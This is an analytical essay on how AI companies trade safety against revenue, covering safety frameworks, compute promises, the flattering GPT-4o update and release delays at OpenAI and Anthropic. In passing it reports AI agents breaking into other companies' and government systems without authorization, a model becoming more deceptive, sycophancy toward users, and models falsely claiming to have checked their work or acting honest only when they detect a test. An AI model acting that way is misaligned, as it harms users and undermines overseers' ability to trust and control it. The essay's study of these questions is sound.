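Most leading developers have a safety framework like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary.

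The frameworks rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level and needed stronger safeguards.

A company can apply this rule without estimating the probability or cost of a cyberattack. Like the upper limit on risk in British safety policy, the rule requires the company to act even if a cost-benefit calculation would favor doing nothing. But it requires nothing extra for a model just below the threshold, and someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

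Leaders also make decisions case by case. Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after two incidents.

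Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company that relies on judgment can respond to a danger that its framework doesn't mention, but it can also do nothing, and outsiders can't tell in advance which it will choose.

Companies combine thresholds and judgment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level.

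### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new "Superalignment" team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team was supposed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI published no estimate of the losses this work might prevent.

The promise was less generous than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If a developer with 100,000 chips sets aside 20,000 for safety and then doubles its total every year, the safety team's share falls from 20% to 2.5% in three years.

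The team seems to have received much less than OpenAI promised. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". About half a dozen unnamed people told Fortune that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. They also said OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the 20% or when the team would get it.

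The safety researchers therefore absorbed the shortage, while other teams kept the chips. OpenAI has not published its reasons for refusing the requests. Demand from product teams is an obvious possible reason, but there is no public evidence that anyone compared the value of the research with the value of the products. A company can easily break a promise to spend a fixed share on safety if outsiders can't check the share.

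### The overly flattering GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and could encourage bad decisions or reinforce delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI then published an unusually detailed account of its mistake. The model had done well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery. The company released the model because of the good results from users.

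This account includes no dollar figure, but OpenAI still gave more weight to a benefit it had measured than to a concern nobody had measured. That benefit was users' approval, which was part of the problem because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The model's flattery harmed users until OpenAI withdrew the release, and public complaints seem to have prompted the withdrawal. OpenAI said afterward that it would block a release over such behavior even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. The case supports quantifying safety concerns, though a test score for flattery would have been much easier to produce than a dollar estimate.

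### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework committed the company to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance that the risks were under control, whatever its competitors did. The third version of the framework dropped that commitment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, listed the change among the company's failings and Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

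Developers often argue that a company that stops alone will lose business to competitors without making the world much safer. OpenAI has made a similar argument, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by its leaders. OpenAI also said that its own pause in training hurt its competitive position.

The argument has some merit, because if four equally capable developers are racing and the most careful one stops, the public still faces the risk from the other three. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive. If a company drops the promise because keeping it might cost too much, its staff and the public have good reason to doubt its other commitments.

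Anthropic has not published an estimate of what a pause would have cost or how much harm it would have prevented. The change lets the company keep its competitive position, while people outside the company bear most of any added risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI both now want rules that would also bind their rivals. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Amodei wants the government to block models that pass certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". OpenAI's leaders also want developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient at each threshold. Such a rule would make caution less costly, because no company would lose customers to a rival that ignored the threshold.

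### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks, which is useful, against unauthorized behavior. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was also more deceptive.

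OpenAI bore the immediate cost in lost sales, but probably for only a month or so, because it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Test results and the judgment of safety staff seem to have influenced the decision, but OpenAI was also under pressure. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorization. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. The public evidence doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered, and it includes no financial figures.

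In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed another delay. The company put off training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Thieves would want the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because they could then run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

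This decision is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would spend to protect outsiders, because theft of the model's weights would also hurt Anthropic. A competitor with the weights could sell the same model without paying to train it, so even a company interested only in profit might have accepted the delay.

On November 30, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no specific incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It is unclear whether this is the delay in the prospectus. If a release that would add 10% to third-quarter revenue slipped by six weeks, the company would lose about $775 million in sales. It could recover part of that by using the idle chips to serve customers.

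The announcement came less than two weeks after protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters and a coalition publicly called the company unsafe. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. Amodei may have wanted a higher safety standard anyway, but the criticism may also have made a delay more attractive.

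### How little of the reasoning is public

None of the public accounts of these decisions includes an expected loss. The companies may have calculated one and kept it private, or they may never have tried. Outsiders know about DuPont's options and Meta's limit on how much revenue its safety staff could cost the company only because internal documents came out. No comparable documents have emerged from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it would be wrong to assume that they made the same calculation.

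Amodei argues that Anthropic's record shows it is willing to make sacrifices for safety. His examples include strict filters on biological questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei also wrote that the company had accepted "costly delays". It had held back some new models because its tools for detecting misuse weren't good enough, and had limited employees' use of another model while it improved monitoring.

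These are real sacrifices if Anthropic had better commercial options. Mowshowitz accepts that they cost the company a lot, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left it little choice, in ways the public couldn't see. Testing Amodei's claim would require knowing what each option would have earned and what Anthropic's leaders expected to happen if they went ahead.

### A request for two more weeks

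Suppose testers find that a new model sometimes tells users it has checked its work when it hasn't, and the safety team asks for two weeks to fix this. The numbers below are invented, and the predictions are inferences from other industries and the few known decisions by AI developers.

The developer has the same revenue as Anthropic did in the third quarter, and the new model would raise it by 10%. Delaying the model by two weeks would therefore cost about $260 million in sales. If half of that would have been profit, the developer would lose $130 million in profit.

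The team could first write its request as an expected loss. It estimates a 5% chance that the behavior will cause a serious incident, such as a hospital installing software that the model falsely said it had tested. Such an incident would cost the developer $500 million in lost customers and legal claims, and other people $4 billion that they couldn't recover. The fix would remove 80% of the risk.

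| Losses counted | Chance of the incident | Expected loss avoided | Worth $130 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's | 5% | $20 million | No |
| The developer's | 50% | $200 million | Yes |
| Everyone's | 5% | $180 million | Yes |
| Everyone's | 0.5% | $18 million | No |

This version would probably get the leaders' attention but then fail. If a company counted only its own losses, the risk would have to be about one in three to justify the delay. The safety team might persuade the leaders to count everyone's losses, but the product team could then dispute the 5% estimate, and nobody has the data to settle the argument. Even the engineers who studied the ammonia plant couldn't agree on such numbers. The sales forecast is also uncertain, but managers are used to relying on those.

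Lawsuits wouldn't close the gap between the developer's losses and everyone's. Amodei denies that liability is enough to ensure safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because "the incentives do not line up". The estimate would be more persuasive if large customers had already complained about false reports, because the developer could then count the contracts it might lose.

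The same request could cite a threshold. Suppose that, before training began, the developer's framework had ruled out releasing any model that makes false claims about its work in more than 1% of tests, and this model does so in 3%. The product team would then have to argue for an exception, and the safety team would no longer have to prove that the delay is worth $130 million. British safety law shifts the burden of proof in a similar way. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of a standard, although the company didn't publish the exact test. This version of the request would probably have the best chance of getting the two weeks.

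The threshold could still fail for several reasons. Many thresholds concern what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack, and might not cover deception. A company can change a limit it set for itself, as DuPont did with PFOA and Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The product team might also get the score below 1% without fixing the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a model could learn to be honest only when it detects a test. Outside evaluators would make the threshold harder to evade, especially if they could choose new tests and publish the results.

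A charge on the product team's budget is another way to change the decision. Suppose headquarters charges the team $20 million for every week that customers use a model with this flaw, and a fix after release would take four weeks. A team judged on profit would release the model, because the $80 million charge is less than the $130 million it would lose by waiting. At $40 million a week, the charge would reach $160 million and the team would wait.

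The charge would probably have little effect on this request, because leaders who badly wanted the release could cancel the charge or refund it. But it could affect earlier decisions. A product team that expected to pay might test for false claims months before the release, when a fix wouldn't delay it. Taking away some of the team's computing power would probably work better than taking money, since the team can't always buy more chips in time.

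But a charge also gives the product team a reason to argue that a false statement was an honest mistake, much as experience rating in Ontario seems to have led employers to manage their compensation claims. A low charge might even make deception seem acceptable once the team had paid for it, as a fine in Haifa did for parents who picked their children up late.

The safety team wouldn't have to argue for a delay if the schedule already included two weeks for safety problems. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. That wait applies to internal use, not customer releases, but a developer could use the same idea for both.

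### Whether shareholders make safety harder to fund

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the company raised a record $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Going public could lead it to spend less on safety if investors object to lost sales. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that investors could punish Anthropic for moving slowly if a competitor released a more powerful model. Injury rates were higher at companies that only just met analysts' earnings forecasts, which suggests that pressure from investors can affect safety.

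On the other hand, a company with $81 billion depends less on its next release. Investors may also prefer a careful developer if they expect accidents to bring lawsuits or strict regulation. SAN suggests that a higher share price for Anthropic could show other developers that safety adds to a company's value. The threat of shareholder lawsuits also makes it riskier to exaggerate how safe a model is.

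The first test gives the optimists only weak support. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay, but investors may have been responding to weekend rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. At the $965 billion valuation that investors gave the company in May, 7% is about $68 billion, almost 90 times the sales that a six-week delay might cost, so the price probably moved for reasons other than the delay's direct effect on sales. One morning's trading also can't show how investors would react if a delay let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

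Shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its directors, and a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements, which Anthropic lists on the first pages of its prospectus, let the founders refuse investors who demand either a faster release or more caution. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

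Delays have happened with and without public shareholders. Anthropic paused some training before its shares were on sale, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while still privately owned. This suggests that going public matters less than who controls the company and how far ahead its competitors are. Investors could have more influence at a developer whose founders don't control the votes, because investors could replace the directors who approved a delay.

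Even at Anthropic, unhappy investors can sell their shares, which makes employees who own shares poorer and new money more expensive to raise. A long delay would also make it harder to pay for the computing power the company has promised to buy, though that would be true even if the company were private.
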